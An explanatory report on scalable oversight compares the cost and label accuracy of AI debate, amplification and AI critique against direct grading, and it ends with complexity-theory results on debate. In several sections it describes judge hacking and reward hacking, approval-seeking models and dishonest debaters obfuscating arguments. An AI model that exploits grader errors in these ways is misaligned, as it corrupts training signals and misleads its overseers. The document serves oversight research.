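# What debate, amplification and AI critique cost per training label, and whether their labels beat direct grading

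## Direct grading and three ways to strengthen it

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a grader scores it, and an update makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. For some tasks, a program can do the scoring by comparing a final mathematical answer with the known one or by running code against tests. Training on these scores is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Much useful work, such as a market analysis or a research plan, can't be checked by a program, so a person or another model has to read it and judge whether it is right. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people for this, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a model.

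A label is a verdict on one output that is used as training data or as reward. It may be "correct" or "incorrect", a score, or a preference between two outputs. The base grader is the judge, human or model, who would label the output without help. In direct grading, this judge reads the task and the answer and gives a verdict. Debate, recursive decomposition and AI-assisted critique are meant to produce a more accurate label by using more model calls, and sometimes more human time. Experimenters test whether they do by comparing the labels with ground truth, the verified correct answer. Much of the evidence therefore comes from mathematics, code and reading comprehension, where ground truth exists, and little comes from the open-ended work that needs the labels.

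### From label to training signal

A judge's verdicts can serve directly as the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a weaker model read each solution to a mathematics problem and vote on it eight times. The share of favourable votes was the reward, so six out of eight gave a reward of 0.75. Human judges cannot read every output of a long training run, so RLHF usually adds a reward model, which learns to predict the human verdicts and scores the remaining outputs.

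Suppose a chain of clinics gives a model an open-ended task, to find out whether text-message reminders reduced missed appointments. The model receives two years of records, writes a script and returns a twelve-page report, which concludes that the share of missed appointments fell from 20% to 15%. The report is wrong because the script deletes every record with a blank attendance field. After the reminders began, several clinics stopped filling in that field for patients who did not come, so the script removed those missed appointments from the data. A base grader who finds the method sensible and the charts clear, and labels the report correct, rewards this flaw along with the rest of the report.

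This error is a false positive. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) regards false positives as the most damaging errors for training because they teach the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas false negatives only withhold reward from good work. Occasional random errors do limited harm. A grader that misses the same kind of flaw every time is worse, because training then favours outputs with that flaw. Judge hacking, a form of reward hacking, occurs when a trained model wins good verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

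The reward alone may not reveal the problem. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, point out that a model pursuing its grader's approval and a model doing what its developers intended can look identical under the grader's oversight, and that if the grader is imperfect, the first model can pursue what looks correct over what is correct. The two models behave differently on cases like the clinic report, where the base grader's label favours the approval-seeking model or at best fails to distinguish them. More reports labelled by the same grader would repeat the mistake. Some episodes therefore need better labels than the training grader can give, especially those where it is likely to be wrong.

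### Debate, decomposition and critique

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, first proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for a human to judge directly. Applied to the clinic question, their game runs as follows:

1. Two models see the question.
2. Each states an answer. One answers that the reminders worked, the other that the records cannot show it.
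3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The second model points to the line that deletes blank records, the first replies that blanks are rare, and the second gives the number of blanks for each month.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One side's gain is the other's loss, so training pushes each model towards whatever wins before this judge.

The judge's verdict is the training label. The exchange can stay short because each debater has reason to go straight to its opponent's weakest point, so the two follow a single line of argument instead of covering every data-cleaning step and statistical choice in the report. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur who cannot evaluate the moves can still learn which of two professionals is probably stronger by watching one game between them.

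All of this depends on the central claim of "AI safety via debate" that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats whether this holds in a particular setting as an empirical question. The claim fails if the honest debater overlooks the blank fields, if the judge cannot follow the dispute about them, or if confident phrasing sways the judge more than the monthly counts do.

Many recent experiments use a form of debate closer to ordinary grading, in which a proposer gives an answer and a critic assesses or attacks it. The critic is freer to agree with the proposer in some experiments than in others. Elasky and colleagues let it agree or disagree. In the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic's reward was one minus the proposer's, before penalties for format and length. The critic therefore gained only when the judge voted against the solution, even though one version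 of its instructions told it to confirm correct work.

Recursive decomposition splits a question into subquestions and doesn't need an opponent. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) first proposed it under the name iterated amplification. A human expert H receives a question Q, here whether the report's conclusion is correct. H first asks which records the script deletes, and a copy of the current model X answers. H reads the answer, then asks how many of the deleted records date from before the first reminder and how many from after. After a fixed number of subquestions, H combines the responses into an answer A. The paper calls the whole system, made up of H and the copies of X, Amplify^H(X).

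In the "iterated" part, X learns to predict A directly from Q. This makes X a better helper, so H and its helpers can handle harder questions in the next round. Christiano and colleagues trained X by imitation in this way, but noted that the combined answers could instead define a reward, which would make them labels in the sense needed here. To limit the human work, a second model can learn to imitate H's choice of subquestions, and H doesn't need to read everything. In their example, H answers a question about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document by looking only at small parts as needed.

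Amplification assumes that the question splits into parts easier than the whole, and that the answers to those parts are sound. Each subquestion goes to an independent copy of the model, which has no side to defend and so has less reason to mislead than a debater trying to win. But nobody gains by finding the report's worst flaw, and if H never thinks to ask about deleted records, the subject may not come up.

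Of the three methods, AI-assisted critique changes direct grading the least. A model reads the task and the report and lists flaws, and the judge checks the list before grading. The debate and amplification proposals already included AI help for evaluators. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to write the critiques. They separated the work into four tasks: producing an answer, saying whether an answer has flaws, describing a flaw, and saying whether that description is valid and helpful. Their key assumption is that judging a description of a flaw is easier than judging the original answer unaided, just as verifying a bug in code is easier than finding it. A judge who would never have thought to count blank fields can count them in a few minutes once a critique mentions them.

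A critic can invent flaws, and a judge who accepts them will reject good reports. A model may also produce work whose flaws it can detect but cannot explain, which Saunders and colleagues give as a reason to improve critique relative to detection. To the judge, a proposer-critic debate that stops after the critic's first speech is the same as a critique. The remaining difference is in training, where a debating critic earns its reward by winning the verdict.

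### Four comparisons

A report that debate raised a judge's accuracy means little unless we know how the judge worked without debate. Studies use four comparison conditions, and their names for these conditions overlap.

| Comparison condition | What the judge has to go on | What a better score than this shows |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without the source | The question and possible answers, but not the text or data behind them | The method carries information from the source to the judge |
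| Consultancy | The case made by one advocate | An opposing voice helps |
| Direct grading with the same material | Everything the assisted judge has, except the assistance | The label is more accurate than the base grader's |
| Accepting the stronger model's answer | No judgment takes place | The judge improves on plain deference |

Only direct grading with the same material tests whether a label beats the base grader.

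Experiments often give the debaters a story and hide it from the judge, to imitate a judge overseeing a far more knowledgeable model. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used science fiction stories, about which the judges could have no prior knowledge. Some experiments then use as their baseline a judge who has seen neither the story nor a debate about it. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) calls this a weak baseline, because the unassisted judge has less information. In the clinic example, it would mean comparing a debate full of quotations from the script with a grader who never received the script, even though a developer who has the script can give it to the grader.

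Michael and colleagues chose a different baseline, consultancy, which they designed as a worst-case version of RLHF. A single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge saw as much argument per round as in a debate, so comparing the two isolates the value of an opponent fairly well. Consultancy is still easy to beat, because a judge who always accepts the consultant's answer is right only half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, warn that the forced dishonesty probably makes it a weak baseline.

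In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend instead of being assigned one at random. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to Fabien Roger, who in 2024 described a model that is trained on the evaluator's belief and so learns to be convincing. Most later experiments use the term more loosely and skip that training, which gives debate a weaker baseline to beat.

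In open consultancy, a judge who always agrees with the model is exactly as accurate as the model. Recchia and colleagues argue that an oversight method should outperform this kind of deference. If a model is right 75% of the time and a judge assisted by it reaches 73%, the assistance may have helped the judge, but simply accepting the model's answers would have been more accurate. Outperforming deference is a fair requirement for anyone who wants correct answers, but deference itself cannot train a model, because it rewards a falsehood as much as the truth. Sudhir and colleagues measure this with the agent score difference, which is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives the true answer when the model argues for it, minus the logarithm of the probability the judge gives the false answer when the model argues for that one. Under pure deference both probabilities are 1, so the difference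 is 0, even though the labels may be mostly accurate.

The remaining comparison is direct grading with the same material, which goes by several names. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, it is the condition where the judge answers a two-choice question alone, unless the task has a hidden article. For tasks with a hidden article, it is a separate condition where the judge reads the article. They wrote that strong evidence for debate would be a clear win over the judge without the article and at least a draw with the judge who has it. Elasky and colleagues use "Direct QA" to mean that a model solves the problem itself, which measures the problem's difficulty and doesn't involve grading an answer. Their nearest equivalent to direct grading is "openings-only consultancy", where the judge sees the problem and the proposed answer without an argument.

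One can also question the same judge twice. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges both before and after a debate which of two statements they believed, to separate the debate's effect from the judges' prior beliefs. They arranged for about half the judges to start from a mistaken general belief. This let them observe changes of judgment in both directions, but it also means that the starting accuracy partly reflects the design and is a poor estimate of an ordinary grader's accuracy.

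### Why accuracy is not enough

Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that match ground truth, can hide the errors that matter most. If 80 of 100 reports are correct and 20 are flawed, a lenient grader that labels them all correct is 80% accurate but misses every flawed report. A careful grader catches most of the flawed reports but wrongly rejects some good ones.

| | Lenient grader | Careful grader |
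|---|---|---|
| Correct reports labelled correct (true positives, TP) | 80 | 64 |
| Correct reports labelled incorrect (false negatives, FN) | 0 | 16 |
| Flawed reports labelled incorrect (true negatives, TN) | 0 | 16 |
| Flawed reports labelled correct (false positives, FP) | 20 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| MCC | 0 | 0.51 |

Both graders score 80%, although the lenient one gave every report the same grade. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, describe the general case, in which one class is much larger and a classifier that always predicts it gets an accuracy equal to that class's share of the data.

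Macro-F1 scores each class separately and takes the plain average, so the 20 flawed reports weigh as much as the 80 correct ones. F1 for a class is the harmonic mean of precision (how many verdicts for that class are right) and recall (how many members of the class the grader finds). For the two classes here:

F1(correct) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1(incorrect) = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

The lenient grader gets per-class F1 scores of 0.89 and 0, and the careful grader gets 0.86 and 0.62. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that a second formula is used under the same name. It averages precision and recall over the classes before computing F1, and they showed that the two results can differ by as much as 0.5. Elasky and colleagues average the per-class F1 scores, as this report does.

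The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the verdicts and ground truth:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)]

MCC runs from −1, when every verdict is wrong, to +1, when every verdict is right, and verdicts decided by coin toss have an expected MCC of 0. For the lenient grader, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and Chicco and Jurman show why 0 is the sensible value to assign. Kenton and colleagues used MCC in their 2026 training runs, where their working definition of reward hacking was a fall in the judge's MCC during training.

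Macro-F1 and MCC do not penalize false positives more than false negatives. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) points out that macro-F1 depends only on the total number of errors affecting a class, not on how many are of each kind. The same is true of MCC when there are two classes. If the careful grader made 16 false positives and 4 false negatives instead of 4 and 16, and its correct verdicts stayed the same, neither score would change, but four times as many flawed reports would earn a reward. For training labels, either score should therefore be reported with the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN).

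## Counting the cost of one label

Each label takes model calls, judging and waiting time, and a procedure that needs little of one can need a lot of another. A model call is one request to a model and its reply. Calls vary in price because providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Judge calls need a separate count because the judge is often a smaller model than its helpers, or a person. A human judge adds minutes of paid reading. Waiting time depends on how many calls must run one after another.

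One-off costs, such as training a critic or preparing the judges, come before the first label. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, recruited 30 people at $35 an hour, gave them a week of training and a week of test questions, and kept 21. Each person answered 48 questions in those two weeks. If each question took ten minutes, the preparation would have taken 240 hours and cost $8,400. That adds $8.40 to each label if the judges produce 1,000 labels, and about 8 cents if they produce 100,000.

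### Model calls

| Procedure | How the calls add up | Calls | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grading | 1 verdict | 1 | 1 |
| Eight votes | 8 verdicts | 8 | 1 |
| One critique, then a verdict | 1 + 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Three-round debate, judged in both orders | 6 speeches + 2 verdicts | 8 | 4 |
| The same debate with best-of-16 speeches | 96 drafts + 96 scores + 2 verdicts | 194 | 7 |
| Decomposition tree, branching 3, depth 3 | 13 splits + 27 leaf answers + 13 combinations | 53 | 7 |

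In the debate, two debaters each speak once in each of three rounds. They speak at the same time, so a round takes one step. The judge then reads the transcript twice, with the debaters' positions swapped the second time, because model judges tend to favour an answer because of where it appears. Khan and colleagues used this precaution. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, also asked their model twice when it chose directly between two summaries. Direct grading therefore takes two calls if the label is a preference.

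Best-of-16 means that a debater writes 16 drafts of each speech, a scorer rates how persuasive each one is, and only the top draft enters the debate. To keep speeches within a word limit, Khan and colleagues generated three candidates for every draft they needed, which raised the number of drafts from 96 to 288 and the total number of calls to 386. Without the extra candidates, each further round of best-of-16 adds 64 calls. If every draft instead receives its own set of replies, the number of calls multiplies with each turn. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached 52,500 debater calls per question this way.

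A decomposition tree also grows by multiplication. With b subquestions at each split and d levels of splitting, it has b^d leaves and (b^d − 1)/(b − 1) internal nodes. Each internal node needs one call to split its question and another to combine the answers:

calls = b^d + 2(b^d − 1)/(b − 1)

For b = 3 and d = 3, this gives 27 + 26 = 53 steps, and one more level raises the total to 161. If a person does the splitting and combining, as in the original form of amplification, 26 of the 53 steps take human time.

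### Dollars and seconds

We can use the clinic report to convert these counts into tokens and time. Suppose the task, the report and its script total 10,000 tokens, and every participant has access to them. Each speech, critique, verdict, split or answer is 500 tokens long, while a scorer writes a single token. Debaters and judges also read the speeches made so far. In the tree, the splitting and leaf calls read all the material, and the combining calls read only three answers. Every step takes ten seconds, and calls that don't depend on each other run in parallel.

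Anthropic's *Pricing*, as of December 2026, lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The larger Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, and the small Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of this length. The table is illustrative. Its first column assumes Sonnet in every role, and its second assumes Opus helpers, with Haiku judging, scoring drafts, splitting and combining.

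| Procedure | Tokens read | Tokens written | Sonnet throughout | Haiku judge, Opus helpers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grading | 10,000 | 500 | $0.025 | $0.0013 | 10 s |
| Eight votes | 80,000 | 4,000 | $0.20 | $0.010 | 10 s |
| One critique, then a verdict | 20,500 | 1,000 | $0.051 | $0.051 | 20 s |
| Three-round debate, both orders | 92,000 | 4,000 | $0.22 | $0.33 | 40 s |
| The same with best-of-16 | 2,186,000 | 49,100 | $4.86 | $5.30 | 70 s |
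| Decomposition tree | 419,500 | 26,500 | $1.10 | $1.37 | 70 s |

If Sonnet handles every call, eight votes and an eight-call debate cost nearly the same, because the 10,000 tokens of shared material far outnumber those in the speeches. But with only 300 tokens of material, the eight votes use 6,400 tokens in total and the debate uses 18,400, nearly three times as many, because the debaters and the judge keep rereading the transcript.

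Measurements of multi-agent debate show the same effect. In this related method, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually without a separate judge. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) tested majority voting and a debate method called ReConcile, each with 12 calls per question. Majority voting used about 15,800 tokens and ReConcile about 33,600, and all the extra tokens were ones the models read. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debate with nine votes across 23 small models and kept generated tokens about equal. Debate still used 3.42 times as many tokens in total and took 1.61 times as long. A comparison that matches only the number of calls, or only the tokens generated, therefore favours debate.

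Token ratios overstate the difference in cost because input tokens are cheaper than output tokens. In the 300-token example, the debate uses 2.9 times the tokens but costs about 1.5 times as much at Sonnet prices. Long reasoning that other calls don't read narrows the gap further. If every call in the clinic example first wrote 5,000 tokens of such reasoning, eight votes would cost $0.60 and the debate $0.62.

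With prompt caching, the provider stores a processed prompt and charges less for reading it again. This saves the most for procedures that reread the most. Anthropic charges Sonnet users 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and one twentieth of the normal price for each later reading. If every prompt starts with the clinic material, the debate falls from $0.22 to about $0.10 and the eight votes fall from $0.20 to about $0.07. Direct grading reads the material only once and saves nothing, so caching cuts the debate's price from nine times that of direct grading to about four times. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* reports that caching can cut the cost of long prompts by up to about 97% and the delay by up to about 60%. Anthropic also halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait. All eight votes fit into one batch, but a debate needs a new batch after every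 round.

Ten seconds per step is optimistic for an elaborate debate. In Khan and colleagues' interactive debates with human judges, each further round typically took 30 to 60 seconds to generate.

Using a cheap judge changes the comparison more than any discount does. A Haiku verdict costs about an eighth of a cent, so adding one Opus critique multiplies the price of a label by 41, although it only doubles the number of calls. The same money would buy 41 Haiku votes or one Opus verdict. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) included both alternatives, a vote of five and a larger single judge, because a procedure with several roles should be compared with the same budget spent without roles. The larger judge is an option only if developers trust it to grade. Debate and critique are meant for cases where they don't, for instance because Opus or a closely related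 model wrote the report.

A human judge's time costs far more than the model calls. Khan and colleagues limited transcripts to 900 words, which a person might read in four minutes. At $35 an hour, that reading costs $2.33, while the six Sonnet speeches cost $0.16. If the same person would need 20 minutes to read the report, direct grading costs $11.67. The cost rises to about $14.20 if the judge reads both the report and the debate, and falls to about $2.50 if the judge reads only the debate. In the second case, the judge sees only what the debaters chose to mention.

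Dollar costs also go out of date quickly, while the ratios between procedures last longer. Lee and colleagues estimated $0.06 for a preference label from GPT-4 and $0.67 for one from a human annotator. They used 2023 prices and left out the cost of training annotators and setting up the model. Their AI label took two calls, each with 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens. The same two calls cost less than half a cent in total with Sonnet 5.5.

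### Random errors and shared errors

A cheap label may be wrong, and the obvious correction is to divide the price by the accuracy. If direct grading at $0.025 is right 70% of the time, each correct label costs $0.036. This figure is a poor guide, however. By the same measure, a free coin toss produces correct labels at no cost at all. The developer cannot pick out the correct labels and discard the rest, so the wrong ones go into training too. A more useful figure is the extra money spent for each error removed:

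cost per error removed = (c₁ − c₀) / (a₁ − a₀)

Here c₀ and a₀ are the price and accuracy of direct grading, and c₁ and a₁ are those of the dearer method.

Take five votes, which cost $0.125. If each vote is right with probability 0.7 and the errors are independent, the majority is right whenever at least three votes are:

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

If the five votes err independently, majority voting raises accuracy from 70% to 83.7%, and each error removed costs $0.73. If all five votes share the same errors, the majority makes those errors too, so accuracy stays at 70% despite the extra ten cents per label.

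Real judges fall somewhere between these cases. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, describe the middle ground with a correlation ρ between the errors of any two voters. In their model, n correlated votes carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

With ρ = 0.5, five votes are worth 1.67 independent votes, and adding more can never raise that above 1/ρ = 2. Using different models as voters doesn't necessarily help. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every three-judge panel of its five best small models. The best panel reached 89.61% accuracy, against 89.55% for the best single judge. The paper cites this as evidence that the top judges make highly correlated errors.

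An average accuracy of 70% can also combine two very different kinds of report. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the reports, but only 10% of the time on the remaining quarter, whose flaws resemble the deleted records in the clinic script. Taking the majority of five votes raises accuracy on the easier reports to 99%, but lowers it on the hard ones to under 1%, because voting makes the more likely verdict even more likely. Overall accuracy rises only to 74.6%, at $2.19 per error removed. The effect on training is worse than that average suggests, because the majority almost never withholds reward from the hidden flaws, as a single vote occasionally did.

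A critique can change the judge's accuracy on those reports by giving it something new to check. If a critique raised accuracy on the hard quarter from 10% to 60% and didn't affect the rest, overall accuracy would be 82.5%. The two calls cost $0.051, so each error removed would cost $0.21. A full debate with the same effect would cost $1.59 per error removed. A debate is therefore worth paying for only where it removes errors that repeated votes leave, and its later rounds only where they remove errors that a single critique leaves. Elasky and colleagues found no measurable benefit from later rounds in their experiments.

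This arithmetic doesn't show whether models correct one another in practice. Nguyen and colleagues compared multi-agent debate with voting under the same limit on the tokens a model could read and write, so every message read from another model left fewer tokens for reasoning. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%, though the gap nearly disappeared when the limit was high. In *MADIAVE* (2025), debate was 87.91% accurate at inferring unstated attributes of items and majority voting was 86.69% accurate, with ten calls each. But the paper matched calls, not tokens, so debate had the larger token budget. In both studies the models answered questions together, so neither tested whether a well-informed critic helps a weaker judge, which is the case that matters most for labels.

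### Using the dearer method on some of the labels

A developer need not choose one procedure for a whole training run. If every output gets a direct grade at price c₀, and a fraction f also goes to a dearer method at price c₁, the average cost of a label is

C = c₀ + f × c₁

With the Sonnet prices above and f = 2%, adding the three-round debate raises the average cost per label to $0.025 + 0.02 × $0.224 = $0.0295, an increase of 18%. For 100,000 labels, the total is about $2,950, compared with $2,500 for direct grading alone and $22,400 for debating everything. Adding the best-of-16 debate instead raises the average to $0.122, nearly five times the price of direct grading. Adding a more expensive method doubles the cost of direct grading alone when f = c₀/c₁, which is 11% for the three-round debate and 0.5% for the best-of-16 version.

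The gain in accuracy depends on which labels go to debate. If direct grading is wrong on a share e₀ of the selected outputs and debate is wrong on a share e₁ of them, overall accuracy rises by f(e₀ − e₁), where f is the share of all outputs sent to debate. With f = 2%, the gain can't exceed two percentage points, even if every selected label was wrong and debate corrected them all. Suppose debate is wrong on 20% of the selected outputs. If the developer selects outputs at random and 30% of the direct grades are wrong, 2,000 debates remove a net 200 errors, at $2.24 each. If the developer can select outputs whose direct grades are wrong 60% of the time, the same number of debates removes a net 800 errors, at $0.56 each.

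Such outputs are hard to find using the base grader's confidence. Disagreement among repeated votes detects random errors, many of which a few more votes would fix anyway. In the example where a quarter of the reports are hard, five votes split on 41% of the hard reports and 41% of the easier ones, so a split doesn't help identify the hard ones. On the other 59% of the hard reports, all five votes agree on the wrong verdict. The cost of any test used to select outputs also belongs in c₀. Five votes on every output would raise c₀ from $0.025 to $0.125, which adds far more than the debates do.

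*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) priced selective multi-agent debate with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. Debating all of 10,000 questions a day cost $31.94, and debating only those that passed a threshold cost $16.19. However, the statistics used for selection identified questions where debate was safe but not those where it was useful.

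## What theory says about judge effort and debater computation

The prices in the previous section assumed a judge who reads the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or communication a problem requires, to analyze how little the judge could read and still give the correct verdict. It defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect, across both the input and the debate transcript, under rules that let the honest debater always win. The debaters can write as much as they like, because only the bits the judge inspects count.

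The number of bits a judge must inspect has a lower bound. The judge picks each bit after seeing the previous ones, and each bit has two possible values, so a judge who inspects ℓ bits can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different positions across all possible debates. If the answer depends on all n input bits, the judge must be able to reach each of them, so ℓ must be at least log₂(n), or about 20 for an input of a million bits. Picking positions at random and allowing errors up to a third of the time can lower this minimum by at most about three bits.

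### One step out of a million

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use cross-examination to get close to this floor. One debater writes out a whole computation, and the other points to a single error in it. Suppose the computation is a circuit of s gates, each combining two earlier bits by AND or OR, and everyone knows the wiring. One debater, Alice, claims the output is 0, and the other, Bob, claims it is 1.

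1. Alice writes down a value for every gate.
2. Bob names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs, or names the output gate if Alice wrote 1 there.
3. The judge reads the number of the gate Bob named, which takes log₂(s) bits.
4. The judge reads Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, which takes three more bits, and checks them.

If the output really is 0, Alice can write the true values, and every gate Bob might name passes the check. If the output is really 1 and Alice writes 0, at least one value is wrong. The first wrong value, in the order of the computation, has two correct inputs, so it can't follow from them, and Bob can name that gate. The judge therefore never needs more than

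log₂(s) + 3 bits.

For a circuit of 2^20 gates, Alice writes 1,048,576 values and the judge reads 23 bits. If the circuit doubles in size, Alice writes twice as many values and the judge reads one more bit.

In the clinic example, Alice would list and justify every operation in the script, Bob would point to the line that deletes blank records, and the judge would rule only on that line. The comparison is loose because a gate has two inputs and a rule that fits in a four-row table, whereas a ruling on the deleted records depends on how the clinics filled in the attendance field.

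The paper's main theorem covers a much larger class of problems. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the input, however long the computation takes. Irving and colleagues showed in 2018 that debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE before a judge who works in polynomial time. Without debate, that judge can answer only questions in NP, where a correct solution is quick to check once someone supplies it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply cross-examination to the judge's own work. Alice writes out the judge's calculation, and Bob points to an error in it. Because the calculation has polynomially many steps, the judge reads only O(log n) bits. They also prove the converse, so the problems that debate can solve with the judge reading O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed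 hint allowed for each input length.

The theorem requires debaters who find the best move however much computation it takes, and a judge who never makes a mistake in the final check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether logarithmic growth still holds when debaters have limited computing power or when the judge relies on human values, and whether it occurs in debates between real language models.

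### Flaws that neither debater can find

Alice doesn't always have to write out everything. In a recursive debate, the debaters start at the output gate and follow one wire at a time towards the input. Alice chooses the wire at each AND gate, and Bob chooses at each OR gate. If the circuit is 20 gates deep, they make 20 moves and the judge reads 21 bits, even if the circuit has a million gates. But to choose the right wire, a debater needs the correct values, which all-powerful debaters can compute but real models may not be able to.

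A dishonest debater can exploit this limit by splitting an easy question into subclaims that are too hard to check. In this situation, called the obfuscated-arguments problem, the honest debater knows that some subclaim is false but can't tell which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A standard test quickly shows both debaters that the number is not prime. Alice, the dishonest debater, claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and asserts that no range contains a factor. To refute her, Bob must name a range that does. Nobody knows an efficient way to find one, since that would amount to factoring the number. If Bob guesses, Alice divides the range he chose into smaller ranges and again asserts that none contains a factor.

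To the judge, an obfuscated argument looks much like an honest argument with many steps, in which each step checked also turns out to be sound. Obfuscation arose without cryptography in earlier debate experiments. It also affects amplification, because a decomposition can contain subquestions that the model can't answer.

One remedy is to give up recursion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires Alice to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check. If the argument has T steps, the honest debater needs computation of order T log T and the judge needs only a constant number of human judgments. The method is called doubly efficient because it limits the work of both. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Alice can't leave a hard subclaim unexpanded, and writing out a search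 through every possible factor of a large number would take far too long.

The debaters must still write the whole argument, even if the judge looks at only one line, and some conclusions have no argument of manageable length that a person could check. The proof also assumes that both models can predict very accurately how a person would judge any step. During training, people answer only the judge's questions, so the number of those questions measures the human effort each label takes.

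Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion but gives Bob, the estimator, an easier task. Alice, the prover, splits the question into q subclaims, and Bob assigns a probability to each instead of looking for the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until a person judges the last one. If Alice names the direction of Bob's error correctly, her reward grows with the size of the error.

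Suppose one of the q subclaims is false and neither model can tell which. Bob gives each a 1/q probability of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 1/q and Alice gains little. Hiding a flaw no longer helps Alice, because she has to find it too.

This works for honest provers only if the argument is stable. A decomposition is ρ-stable if shifting the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. When the only available arguments are unstable, Alice can lose while defending a correct answer, so the protocol produces false negatives rather than false positives.

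The theoretical bound on the number of calls to Alice's model in a debate with Bob grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. It grows this fast because Bob has to represent a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Going from three subclaims to ten multiplies the bound by about seven million, so the theorem is useful only for small q. It also guarantees honest behaviour only on average over questions. The proof constructs Bob with an algorithm that needs the correct answers at every step and, in the paper's words, "cannot be run". It shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but one would have to be found by training, which later experiments have attempted. The 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

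### Evidence that survives a few errors

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, handle the same stable arguments with a simpler protocol in which Bob makes no estimates. Their example is a research paper whose statistical assumption counts as justified if a majority of sound published papers support it. Alice lists the papers and says that two thirds of them support the assumption.

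If the claim is false, at most half the papers support it, so Alice has mislabelled at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all papers. Bob picks a paper at random from the two thirds that Alice listed as supporting. The chance of landing on a mislabelled one is at least

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

Bob doesn't need to know which papers Alice has misreported to have a chance of finding one with a single random check. The inverse of this chance is the fractional block sensitivity, ρ, which is 4 here. It measures how easily a few well-hidden errors could overturn the conclusion.

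For any other way of combining subclaims, Bob solves a small optimization problem. He gives each subclaim a weight so that every set of subclaims whose reversal would flip the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and he makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible. That smallest sum is ρ, and Bob picks each subclaim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the false subclaims form one of those sets, so Bob picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. If Alice lists 66 of 99 papers as supporting, 17 of the 66 must be wrong before the majority disappears, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

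If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single error overturns the majority and ρ rises to 50. The rules limit ρ, and Alice loses immediately if Bob shows that her argument exceeds the limit. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable because an argument built from many fuzzy judgments shouldn't depend on any single one. But the limit excludes many good arguments. When a conclusion needs all q of its subclaims, as in a mathematical proof, ρ equals q and random checking has no advantage.

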